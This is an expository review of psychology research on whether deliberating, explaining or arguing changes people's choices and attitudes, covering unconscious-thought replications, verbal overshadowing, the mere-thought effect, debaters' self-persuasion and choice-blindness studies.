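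Other attempts to repeat the car result have had mixed success. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008), Felix Acker failed to repeat it with 98 students and found little support for it when he combined 17 experiments. By 2012 Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had counted 55 published experiments. Distraction led to better choices in 25, thinking led to better choices in 4, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference.

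In a 2011 meta-analysis, Madelijn Strick, Dijksterhuis and several colleagues argued that distraction can lead to better choices than thinking, but only under the right conditions. For example, people had to form a general impression of each option, and word-search puzzles worked better as a distraction than anagrams. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn then ran four experiments designed to meet those conditions. None found an advantage for distraction, and when they made the choice more complex, thinking led to better choices, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

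These experiments were also small, so Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues repeated one of them with 399 students in Amsterdam (*On making the right choice*, 2015). Each student chose between four cars and between four apartments. Before one choice they thought about the options, and before the other they did a word-search puzzle for three minutes. Half of the students had to think for three minutes, and the other half thought for as long as they wanted. Students chose the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the thinking time was fixed (59.4 per cent) or not (56.9 per cent) made no reliable difference. For each student's first choice alone, the results were 55.6 per cent after thinking and 55.2 per cent after the puzzle.

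Someone might start out thinking that no effect is as likely as an effect of about the size its supporters had reported. The researchers calculated that, after seeing these results, she should think no effect is nearly eight times as likely.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues then combined 61 comparisons from the published experiments. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. But the experiments that found a reliable advantage were mostly small, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. When the researchers adjusted for this, the average fell to 0.018.

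Supporters of the theory that distraction improves choices had reported six experiments with 322 people in total. In these, 62 per cent of the distracted people chose the best option, almost exactly the same share as in the large Amsterdam study. Only 31 per cent of the people who deliberated chose it, compared with 58 per cent in Amsterdam. So the supposed benefit of distraction came from unusually poor choices by the people who deliberated, which did not recur in the large study.

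Three minutes of thinking did not help students choose cars either. Students who could stop when they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think most people make up their minds while reading about the options. If so, the experiment compares two ways of spending a few minutes after the decision, which would explain why neither makes much difference.

### Describing a face

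Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that describing a bank robber makes people worse at recognising him, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. It has replicated better than the car study, although the effect is smaller than they first reported. For the *Registered Replication Report*, each of 31 laboratories had to test at least 50 people in each group, far more than in most experiments in this field. The students spent five minutes either describing the robber or, as controls, listing countries and their capitals, and later tried to pick him out of eight photographs.

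While the studies were under way, one laboratory noticed that the instructions had two tasks in the wrong order. Students were describing the robber straight after the video and then doing a crossword for 20 minutes before they saw the photographs, whereas in the original experiment the crossword came first. The organisers kept these studies and, before anyone had analysed the results, asked for a second set in the original order, which 22 of the laboratories ran. The effect was 4 per cent when students described the robber before the crossword, and 16 per cent when they did so afterwards, just before they saw the photographs. A 2001 meta-analysis had put it at about 12 per cent.

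Swapping the tasks in the second set meant that the students described a face 20 minutes after seeing it and had no break before the photographs. Earlier studies had found a weaker effect when people waited between describing a face and trying to recognise it, so the missing break is probably part of the explanation. If so, describing a face interferes with memory of it only temporarily. Wilson similarly thought that people who analyse their reasons later drift back to their old weights, though he had much less evidence for this.

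People can also recognise things other than faces better than they can explain them. Hogarth describes a 1976 study by Benny Shanon in which people could usually tell which films of moving objects were physically impossible, but made many more mistakes when they tried to reason out how the objects would move. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that people who had to say their thoughts aloud did worse on problems that need a sudden insight, but not on problems they could solve step by step.

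### Conditions that survive

Hogarth suggests asking how biased people's first reactions to a task are likely to be and how hard the task is to analyse correctly. The table gives his predictions about whether first reactions or analysis will be more accurate.

| | Easy to analyse | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reactions very biased** | Analysis | Analysis | Unclear |
| **Somewhat biased** | Analysis | Little difference | Intuition |
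| **Hardly biased** | No difference | Intuition | Intuition |

The top left corner holds cases like the optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal, where anyone can settle the matter with a ruler. The advertisements belong at the bottom right. Hogarth had not tested the scheme as a whole when he proposed it, and it is hard to apply to oneself, because people with biased intuitions often feel sure of them. He suggests looking at how someone acquired the intuition. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, so their intuitions can improve. A bank officer who turns down a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

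People can also analyse an easy problem badly because they don't know the method. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave 1,706 people problems in statistical reasoning that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One group had to answer quickly, another had to think slowly, and a control group worked as normal. The fast group did clearly worse than the controls. The slow group did only slightly better than the controls, and the evidence for that gain was inconclusive. So experiments that compare only fast and slow thinkers probably exaggerate how much slowing down helps, since much of the gap comes from the harm of rushing.

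The researchers also tested whether each person knew the statistical rule behind a problem, and the results helped predict who got it right. In one problem, people read about Linda, who was a student activist against discrimination. Most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who know this rule may remember it if they slow down, but those who don't may just think more carefully about how much Linda sounds like a feminist.

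Thinking longer is most likely to help when a person knows a method that suits the problem, can look at the facts instead of recalling them, and has not already made up her mind. It is most likely to hurt when her judgement rests on impressions that are hard to put into words and she has to explain them just before she chooses. The evidence for this harm is strongest for faces, where the effect looks real but modest. For jams, posters and paintings, the evidence comes from much smaller experiments. If she has already decided, a few more minutes of thought will probably make little difference, and distracting herself with anagrams for those minutes is no better.

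## Does thinking alone make attitudes more extreme?

Thinking about something can make a person's attitude towards it more extreme, even without new information. Psychologists call this the mere-thought effect, and the psychologist Abraham Tesser began testing it in the early 1970s. Mild liking can grow stronger, and so can mild dislike. Someone who has already chosen a car or a candidate, for example, may not change her mind by thinking for longer, but she may come to feel more strongly about her choice.

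### Ninety seconds of thought

Sadler and Tesser (1973) played people a recording of a supposed partner who either complimented or criticised them. Some listeners then thought about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the pleasant one more than the distracted listeners did, and disliked the unpleasant one more (reported in Gladding 2008, *Structure on Attitude Polarization*). In 1975, Tesser and Conlee found that the effect grows with time spent thinking. On issues such as whether prostitution should be legal, 35 per cent of people took a more extreme view after thinking for 30 seconds and 60 per cent after three minutes (reported in Abeywickrama 2020, *Pro-Attitudinal Advocacy, Depolarization, and Communicative Intentions*).

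In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975), 64 students rated 30 invented people from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). Each person was described on a card, with four adjectives for half of the students and eight for the rest. The researchers then picked two people whom the student had rated +3 or +4 and two rated −3 or −4. The student read each of these cards again, handed it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering general-knowledge questions before giving a new rating.

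Among the students who thought, 52 per cent of the ratings became more extreme, compared with 39 per cent among the distracted students. The difference, about one rating in eight, only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The figure for the distracted students is probably high because it is hard to use a 15-point scale the same way twice.

The whole effect came from the people with four adjectives. The table shows how far the ratings moved on average, in scale points, with a plus sign for movement away from neutral.

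| | After thinking | After distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Four adjectives | +0.53 | −0.34 |
| Eight adjectives | −0.13 | −0.13 |

With four adjectives, more than a third of the gap between the groups comes from distracted students' ratings moving back towards neutral. Some of this movement is expected, because the researchers had picked ratings well away from the middle, and ratings picked that way tend to be less extreme the next time. This would affect both groups, so the comparison is fair. But students who thought about a person for a minute and a half still ended up only about half a point from where they began.

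### Tesser's explanation

Tesser's explanation relies on schemas, the organised knowledge a person already has about a kind of thing. A schema influences which thoughts come to mind, and those thoughts tend to agree with the person's first impression. She infers new things that fit the impression, interprets ambiguous facts to fit it, and forgets or dismisses facts that don't. Her feelings depend on her beliefs, so as those beliefs become more consistent, her overall evaluation becomes more extreme.

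Suppose a woman has five impressions of a new colleague: he is helpful (+3), funny (+3), punctual (+2), quiet (−1) and untidy (−2). If her overall evaluation is the average, it is 1.0. On the train home she decides that someone so helpful must also be generous (+3), which raises the average to about 1.3. She then reinterprets his quietness as thoughtfulness (+1), which raises it to about 1.7. Finally, she forgets that he is untidy, and the average of the remaining five impressions is 2.4. Her evaluation has more than doubled, although she has learned nothing new about him.

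Researchers have some evidence for each of these steps. When Sadler and Tesser asked people to list their thoughts, those who had been thinking about the partner listed more that agreed with their first impression than those who had been distracted. Fowler's *Self Generated Attitude Change* (2007) describes a 1977 experiment on reinterpretation, in which Tesser and Cowan gave people three traits of a person and then added a fourth. Attitudes were more likely to become extreme when the fourth trait was ambiguous, and people tended to interpret it in whichever sense matched the other three.

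The best-known evidence that people dismiss unwelcome facts comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that favoured it and one that did not. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both said afterwards that their views had become stronger. But as *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on violent video games, points out, Lord and colleagues asked people only how much they thought their views had changed. In later experiments, people again reported becoming more extreme, but their ratings, if anything, moved slightly towards the middle. Tesser's experiments avoid this problem because they compare ratings.

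If the effect depends on schemas, it should be larger for subjects a person knows well. Tesser and Leone (1977) tested this by asking men and women to think about football and women's fashion, assuming that the men knew more about football and the women more about fashion. Lu (2015), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, reports that thinking made the women's attitudes more extreme about fashion but not football, and the men's more extreme about football but not fashion. Tesser and Leone also found that thought had more effect on attitudes to individuals than to groups. People seem to have richer ideas about what individuals are like. In a later study by Millar and Tesser, for example, people sorted cards describing individuals into more piles than cards describing groups.

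This seems to conflict with the experiment in which people polarised more when they had four adjectives instead of eight, but the two experiments varied different things. A schema is general knowledge that helps a person fill in what she has not been told, and a short description leaves her more to fill in. The effect should therefore be largest for someone who knows a lot about a kind of thing but has few facts about the particular case.

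Patricia Linville found in 1982 that people who rated a chocolate-chip cookie on six features gave it less extreme overall evaluations than people who rated it on two, so a more complex view led to a more moderate attitude. Millar and Tesser (1986) replied that complex knowledge makes attitudes more extreme only when its parts are correlated. A cookie can be chewy without being buttery, so its good and bad points partly cancel out. Someone committed to a political party, on the other hand, probably thinks its economic policy, leader and record are all good, and these beliefs support each other.

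### Confidence, and what happens after five minutes

On Tesser's account, more time to think should produce more supporting thoughts and a more extreme attitude. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone (2011) argue in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* that people's confidence in those thoughts also matters. In three experiments, they found that confidence helped explain the effect independently of the number of thoughts. They also found that the effect reversed when people had too much time.

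In the studies Abeywickrama describes, people who think for 60 seconds are more likely to move back towards neutral than people who think for 180 seconds. After 300 seconds, moderation becomes common again. Clarkson and colleagues link this return to moderation to the difficulty of finding more thoughts. A woman who easily thinks of four good things about her senator feels sure of them. If she has to think for another two minutes and finds nothing more, she may take this as a sign that there is not much to say for the senator, and start to doubt the first four.

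Abeywickrama describes later experiments by the same group that are harder to explain by saying that people who run out of favourable thoughts start on unfavourable ones, as a supporter of Tesser's account might. Some people had produced more thoughts against their own attitude than for it. When the researchers used false feedback to raise these people's confidence in their thoughts, their attitudes became more moderate. Confidence seems to strengthen whatever people have been thinking, including doubts about their own attitude.

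The confidence account might also explain why the students in Tesser and Cowan's experiment who had been thinking listed no more thoughts than those who had been distracted, and no more thoughts that agreed with their first impression. Tesser and Cowan blamed the measure, since the students had unlimited time to write and could think of new things as they wrote. That is plausible, but their experiment then gives only indirect evidence that thinking produces extra thoughts.

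A simpler explanation may be that people who think about an issue silently repeat their verdict on it. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked 150 students for their opinions on issues such as nuclear power and capital punishment, repeating some issues up to five times before a final rating. When students had only said which side they were on, their final ratings were more extreme on the issues they had answered more often. When they had marked a nine-point scale each time, repetition made no difference, perhaps because they remembered roughly where they had put the mark. In a second study, repetition also led to more extreme ratings when people gave their opinions aloud. Downing and colleagues suspect that silent repetition contributes to the mere-thought effect, but admit they have no direct evidence that people silently repeat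 their opinions.

### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Thinking about something has less effect on attitudes when people can check their thoughts against the thing itself. In 1976 Tesser had people think about paintings that were either in the room or out of sight. According to Gladding, attitudes became most extreme when the paintings were out of sight, less so when they were in view, and least of all among distracted people. Abeywickrama adds that this held only for women. Similarly, Leone later found that the attitudes of people who were afraid of snakes became more extreme when they thought about an absent snake than when they thought about one that was present.

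Asking people where their feelings come from can also reverse the effect. Tesser, Leone and Clary (1978) studied people who were afraid of public speaking. Those who had to explain their fear felt less anxious when they gave a short speech than those who simply thought about public speaking and those who did neither. Fowler interprets this to mean that people who look for the origins of a fear find faulty reasoning there and abandon it.

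Explaining a fear is similar to what Timothy Wilson and his colleagues asked the women who wrote about posters to do. So mere thought should make attitudes more extreme, and analysing reasons should make them more moderate. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, compared the two in an online experiment with 204 people at the University of Connecticut. Participants thought about alcohol or non-organic food, analysed the reasons for their attitudes, or did a distracting task. On a multi-question scale, thinking made attitudes slightly more extreme and analysing reasons made them slightly more moderate, as expected.

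The results on single questions were much less clear. Some participants had also done a task meant to activate their existing knowledge of the topic. Thinking and analysing reasons both made attitudes more extreme among women who had not done this task and more moderate among women who had. Neither had much effect on men. Min could not tell whether this was a real and complicated pattern or an accident of sampling or measurement. An accident seems more likely, since dividing 204 people by treatment, task and sex leaves only around 20 in each group. Even the clearer result consists of two small effects that depend on which questions one counts.

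The role of personality is also unclear. Lu reports that when people were told to think about something, the attitudes of those who don't enjoy mental effort became more extreme. When people had time but no instruction to think, the attitudes of those who do enjoy it became more extreme, perhaps because only they used the time to think. Fowler predicted that the effect of extra thinking time would depend on how well people tolerate ambiguity, but did not find this.

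### Explaining how a policy works

People often think they understand everyday things, such as toilets and combination locks, until someone asks them to explain how they work. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that strong political views rest on the same mistake. If so, asking people to explain a policy step by step should reveal their ignorance and moderate their views. Asking them to list reasons should not have this effect, because people can cite a value, a principle or something they have heard without knowing much about the policy.

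In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Extremity, measured from 0 to 3 as the distance of a person's position from the midpoint, fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among those who gave their positions both before and after explaining. Other participants gave their positions only afterwards, in case people felt obliged to sound humbler after a poor explanation, and their extremity averaged 1.19.

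A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining a policy with listing reasons. Explaining again made positions more moderate and listing reasons left them unchanged, but the difference between the two groups was borderline significant. In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among those with strong views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained the policy.

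Fernbach and colleagues hoped that political debates would go better if opponents first discussed how policies work. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant. The FORRT replication atlas's page for the original study, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues (2023).

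These replications are much larger than the original studies, so asking people to explain a policy probably does little to moderate their political views. It does seem to make them notice how little they know. Perhaps their views don't change because those views never depended on knowing how the policy works. Someone who opposes a carbon tax because he distrusts the government can fail to explain the tax and still distrust the government as much as before.

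Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief they already hold come to hold it more strongly. In Min's experiment, by contrast, analysing reasons made attitudes slightly more moderate. The results may differ because people have heard the arguments for their political positions many times and can repeat them easily, while few have arguments ready to defend their feelings about non-organic food.

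### From minutes of thought to years of conviction

Lu wanted to know how people such as the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers, who had no substantial connection to a terrorist organisation, become radical without a recruiter. Lu attributes this to extrapolation, in which someone with a few mildly unfavourable beliefs about a group guesses that worse things are also true of it and later mistakes the guesses for facts.

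To test this, Lu had 115 students read 12 statements about the students of an invented foreign university, supposedly from visitors. Nine were moderately negative, such as that the students "seem compelled to conceal and evade", and three were moderately positive. Sixty participants then rated how likely it was that 12 other, more extreme statements were also true, six of them very positive and six very negative. The other 55 solved algebra problems. On a scale from −5 to +5, participants who had judged the extreme statements rated the foreign students −2.67 on average, while those who had done algebra rated them −1.91. The effect was *d* = 0.41, nearly twice the size that Albarracin and Shavitt consider typical for attitude change.

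Participants then tried to pick out the original 12 statements from a list of 48. Those who had extrapolated made an average of 1.58 more false recognitions of very negative statements than of very positive ones, while the others showed almost no difference. Statistically, these memory errors accounted for most of the effect on attitudes. But the memory test came after the attitude questions, so condemning the foreign university may have made students more likely to misremember bad things about it. Lu cites earlier research in which the errors caused the attitude change, not the reverse.

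A passing thought could plausibly have a lasting effect if people confuse their guesses with facts. The woman on the train may forget within a day that she only inferred her colleague's generosity, and she will then start her next round of thinking with a higher opinion of him. Lu's experiment does not quite show people doing this alone, however, because the experimenter supplied the extreme ideas. The students had to judge whether their foreign counterparts "exploit others for personal gain", which might never have occurred to them.

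We can't infer much from these experiments about terrorism, or even about ordinary political conviction. The participants were mostly students rating strangers or policies with little at stake, and the ratings moved by less than a point. The researchers usually took the second rating within minutes, so it is hard to say whether the change would have lasted a week. The effect also seems to reverse at five minutes of thought, so we can't assume that three years of thought would have a much larger effect than three minutes.

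A person who broods for years returns to the subject for a few minutes at a time, perhaps thousands of times, rather than thinking in one very long session. He repeats his verdict and forgets which of his beliefs began as guesses. If he avoids the people he resents, he also never has the equivalent of the painting in the room. Each of these conditions seems to favour more extreme attitudes in the laboratory, so their effects plausibly add up over time, but these experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to find out. People with long-held convictions have usually also read about the subject, talked to people who agree and defended their position to people who do not, so thinking alone may be only a small part of how those convictions form.

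## Do people talk themselves into positions they argue for?

People mostly defend what they already believe, so we can't tell from everyday arguments whether defending a position strengthens the belief or only expresses it. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning positions at random. If people then move towards the view they were assigned, their earlier opinions can't be the reason. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, which means coming to believe a position by producing one's own arguments for it. In studies of the mere-thought effect, by contrast, experimenters don't assign a side.

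Irving Janis and Bert King tested self-persuasion in 1954, partly because of what they had seen happen to debaters who had to take a side they disagreed with. According to Joseph (1970), *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitudes*, participants first predicted how many commercial cinemas would still be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when someone would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some argued aloud for a particular answer while others listened. One person spoke to two listeners, and they then swapped roles for a new topic, according to the popular article *How To Make People Change Their Own Minds*.

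On two of the three topics, the speakers changed their predictions more than the listeners did. On the third, both groups changed theirs by about the same amount, but speaking tended to increase the confidence of those who had changed. Speakers and listeners encountered the same arguments, so something about speaking seems to have caused the difference.

Janis and King thought the speakers convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments. In a second study, in 1956, people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who concentrated on reading a prepared speech well. But in two experiments in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972), improvising a speech or letter generally changed attitudes no more than reading the material did. Little also reviewed the earlier research, listed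 several studies in which active participants changed more than passive ones, and concluded that no single explanation fits them all.

### Debaters who argue the side they are given

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether people talk themselves into positions they argue for at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, two of them online. These competitions randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion, such as breaking up big technology companies. Teams have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour. The study included 473 debaters from 58 countries and covered 19 motions. Most of the debaters were students, and on average they had more than two years of debating experience.

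The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of each competition, between the preparation and the debate, and after the debate but before the result. They measured factual beliefs, confidence and attitudes. For factual beliefs, debaters considering a motion that regretted the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. If true, this would help the side arguing for the motion. For confidence, debaters estimated the probability that teams on a given side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate was excluded, so a high opinion of their own speaking should not have affected the answer. For attitudes, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such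 as a group that campaigns for free movement.

Debaters had a better chance of winning a cash prize if they answered the first two questions more accurately, and the researchers paid out some of the donations. The table shows the average gap between debaters arguing for a motion and those arguing against it. A positive number means each side leaned towards the position it had to defend.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
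|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At the start of the competitions, before anyone knew the motions, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to make their beliefs diverge. The gap in donations was not statistically significant before the debate, but it was afterwards. About half of the apparent growth in the confidence gap arises because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online competitions, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate. The remaining rise of about one point could easily be chance.

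Before the debate, the gaps were 0.26 standard deviations for factual beliefs, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for donations. The first two are about as large as the typical effect of a message or programme designed to change attitudes, although nobody had yet tried to persuade the debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their average of 0.18 with seven earlier laboratory studies, which averaged 0.87. In those studies, people had, for example, negotiated a wage on behalf of an invented union or advised others on an investment. Leaving out donations would raise the competition average to about 0.25, still less than a third of the laboratory average.

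The researchers suggest that psychologists tend to publish large effects and to pick topics that leave plenty of room for self-persuasion. They knew of an exact replication for only one of the earlier studies, and its effects were about half the original size. The competition figures are probably the better guide to how far people persuade themselves outside the laboratory, though they also varied widely by topic. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

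Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably narrow the gaps between debaters assigned to opposite sides, although the study was only large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall of about half in the gap in factual beliefs and could easily have missed a smaller one. Debaters did take in opposing arguments, and the number they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs between left-wing and right-wing debaters shrank from 4.6 points before the debate to 1.4 afterwards. The researchers point out that many debaters had been arguing against their own politics, so the debate did not reinforce the political division, while giving everyone an hour's practice at defending their assigned side.

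On the second day of the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent of its size just after the debate, even though the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in between. Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, against 10 for the rest, but their gap in confidence was no smaller.

The online competitions also randomly set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize did not change the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to about 5, a drop the researchers could not distinguish from chance. In their abstract, they describe self-persuasion as robust to a tenfold increase in incentives. That seems right for factual beliefs, but for confidence the data are also compatible with the larger prize cutting the effect by half or more.

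### Defending an answer one never gave

A debater knows that the side she argues is not her own, but in choice blindness a person doesn't notice that someone has swapped her recorded choice or answer for another. In the original experiment, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for something that did not happen as described. The reasons cannot have caused the choice, because the person never made it. Outside the laboratory it is much harder to tell whether someone's reasons produced her choice or came afterwards, and it is similarly unclear whether an AI model's reasoning text reflects what produced its answer.

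Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, did the same with political opinions at Lund University in Sweden. In the first experiment, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements, for example that the state should take back control of elementary schools from municipalities. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out each statement and said what their mark meant. The other half also explained why they held that view. All participants could change an answer that looked wrong.

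Participants accepted 52 per cent of the reversed answers as their own. They were more likely to correct an answer when their original view was both strong and confident. Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The table shows the share of answers on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer. It includes a replication with 232 people that used the same procedure plus some extra measures.

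| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Replication, minutes later | Replication, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Reversed answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Answers left alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

About one answer in eight crosses the midpoint anyway, presumably because some people start close to it. Allowing for that, roughly a third of the reversals that people accepted seem to have changed which side they were on a week later. This is a surprisingly large effect for a single false mark on a screen. An earlier choice-blindness study with faces found a short-term change but none after a week.

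Explaining the false answer made the change larger. In the first experiment, people who accepted a reversal and only acknowledged it moved about 20 points towards the false answer on the 100-point scale, while those who also explained it moved about 29. In the replication, the figures were about 20 and 32. A week later, across both experiments, people who had only acknowledged the answer were still about 10 points from their original view, and people who had explained it were still about 20 points away.

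These comparisons cover only the answers that people accepted, and explaining also affected which answers those were. People who had to give reasons corrected 53 per cent of the reversals in the first experiment, against 44 per cent for the others, and the difference was much the same in the replication. Perhaps some of them noticed the error when they could not think of a reason. When Strandberg and colleagues counted every reversed answer, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, and either result could be chance. So part of the 10-point effect may come from selection, if the answers that survived an explanation were the ones on which people's views were easiest to move. However, people's initial confidence did not predict how far their answers shifted later, which counts against this. Still, having to explain an answer seems to have helped some people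 notice the reversal and moved the rest further towards the reversed answer.

If producing arguments changes people's minds, those who argue for longer should presumably change more. The replication timed people's explanations, which took 93 seconds on average, and found no such relation for the false answers people accepted. For those they eventually corrected, people who took longer shifted slightly more towards the false answer. The researchers suspect that they had started to argue for it before noticing the error. Alternatively, people with less settled views may have taken longer to notice.

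Participants in the replication also took a test of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People with higher scores corrected more of the reversed answers, but when they accepted one, their attitudes moved about as far as anyone else's. How involved people said they were in politics predicted neither how many reversed answers they corrected nor how far their attitudes moved.

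### Why would arguing change a person's mind?

One explanation is that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that someone who believes what she is saying gives fewer signs of insincerity, so self-deception can be socially useful. The timing at the debating competitions fits this explanation, because the gaps appeared before anyone had made a speech. Debaters whose beliefs already favoured their assigned side also scored slightly higher with the judges, but Schwardmann and colleagues call this evidence only indicative because it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The theory doesn't obviously explain the Swedish results, because the experimenter asked for reasons but did not argue back, so participants had nobody to win over.

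Those results fit better with Daryl Bem's 1967 proposal that people infer their own views partly from what they see themselves say and do, much as they infer other people's. A participant who sees her own mark on the "disagree" side of the scale has some evidence that she disagrees. If she vaguely remembers marking 75 but later sees her answer recorded as 25, she might reasonably settle near 50. Strandberg and colleagues found that the average shift shortly afterwards was about half the distance the software had moved the answers, and they see nothing irrational in it. On Bem's view, explaining the answer only gives her more evidence about what she thinks. His proposal doesn't explain the debaters well, though, because they all knew their positions had been assigned at random.

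Festinger and Carlsmith offer a related explanation in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). They argue that people feel uncomfortable saying something they do not believe, unless they have a good enough outside reason for saying it, and that changing their minds relieves the discomfort. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it had been fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35, those paid $20 at −0.05, and those who had told no one anything at −0.45. The researchers dropped 11 students, leaving only 20 in each group. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, including two who had told the next participant that the experiment was really boring, so the exclusions may have made that group look more persuaded. In any case, a debater has an excellent outside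 reason for what she says, so she should feel little discomfort.

Janis and King's own explanation was that people who have to make a case look for points in its favour, and may remember those points better because they came up with them. Before the debates, debaters listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. A debater who forgets that she searched harder for arguments on her side will take the extra ones as a sign that it is stronger. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs, 44 per cent of the effect on confidence and 58 per cent of the small effect on donations. These shares are rough, since a debater who has come to believe in her side may also count more points as arguments for it.

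The part about memory has less support. In Little's study, people's recall of the material did not account for their changes in attitude. The timings in the Swedish replication don't help either, since people who spent longer producing reasons presumably had more of them to remember.

Expecting to argue for a position may be enough to move people towards it. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students that they would have to write in support of an assigned side, either general or specialised college education. They judged whether each of ten statements about the issue was valid, then gave their opinions, but never wrote the arguments. On a 20-point scale, where higher numbers favoured specialised education, those who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0 and those who expected to argue for general education averaged 9.4.

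Greenwald's students who expected to defend the view they already held accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many from each side. So some of what looks like self-persuasion may come from people considering the opposing case more fairly than they usually do. This can't fully explain the factual beliefs at the competitions, because judges who answered the same questions with no side to defend were more accurate than the debaters, with a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize against about 65 per cent.

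The evidence doesn't settle which of these explanations is right, and they may apply in different situations. A biased search for arguments explains much of the change in people who know they are playing a role. When people think the position is their own, most of the change seems to come from seeing it recorded as theirs, since those who gave no reasons still moved about 20 points.

### Objections and replies

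In many self-persuasion experiments, participants could guess what the researchers hoped to find and respond accordingly. They might also take being assigned a side as a hint that the experimenter thinks it is right. Greenwald worried about this after a first version of the experiment and rewrote the instructions to encourage objective judgement. The effect on how students judged the statements shrank but did not disappear.

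Debating competitions routinely assign sides by a public random draw, so debaters cannot take their assignment as a hint about which side is right. Only 19 per cent of the debaters guessed roughly what the study was about, and leaving them out did not weaken the results. The researchers also asked different factual questions before and after each debate, so debaters could not repeat their earlier answers. In the Swedish experiments, participants thought they were reporting their own views, so they had no assigned opinion to play along with. But someone who has just told an experimenter why she opposes a policy may not want to support it on paper a few minutes later. The results from a week later therefore deserve more weight, because this pressure should be weaker by then, although the same researchers were collecting the answers.

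Most of the participants were also young and educated. The average age was about 23 in both Swedish experiments and 21.5 at the competitions, where debaters leaned to the left. Strandberg and colleagues accept that their work needs repeating with a representative sample, and mention unpublished data from the 2016 US election suggesting that some of the effects extend to a broader population. Debaters' practice at arguing for things they don't believe might make them less likely to persuade themselves, but they also care a great deal about winning, which might make them more likely to.

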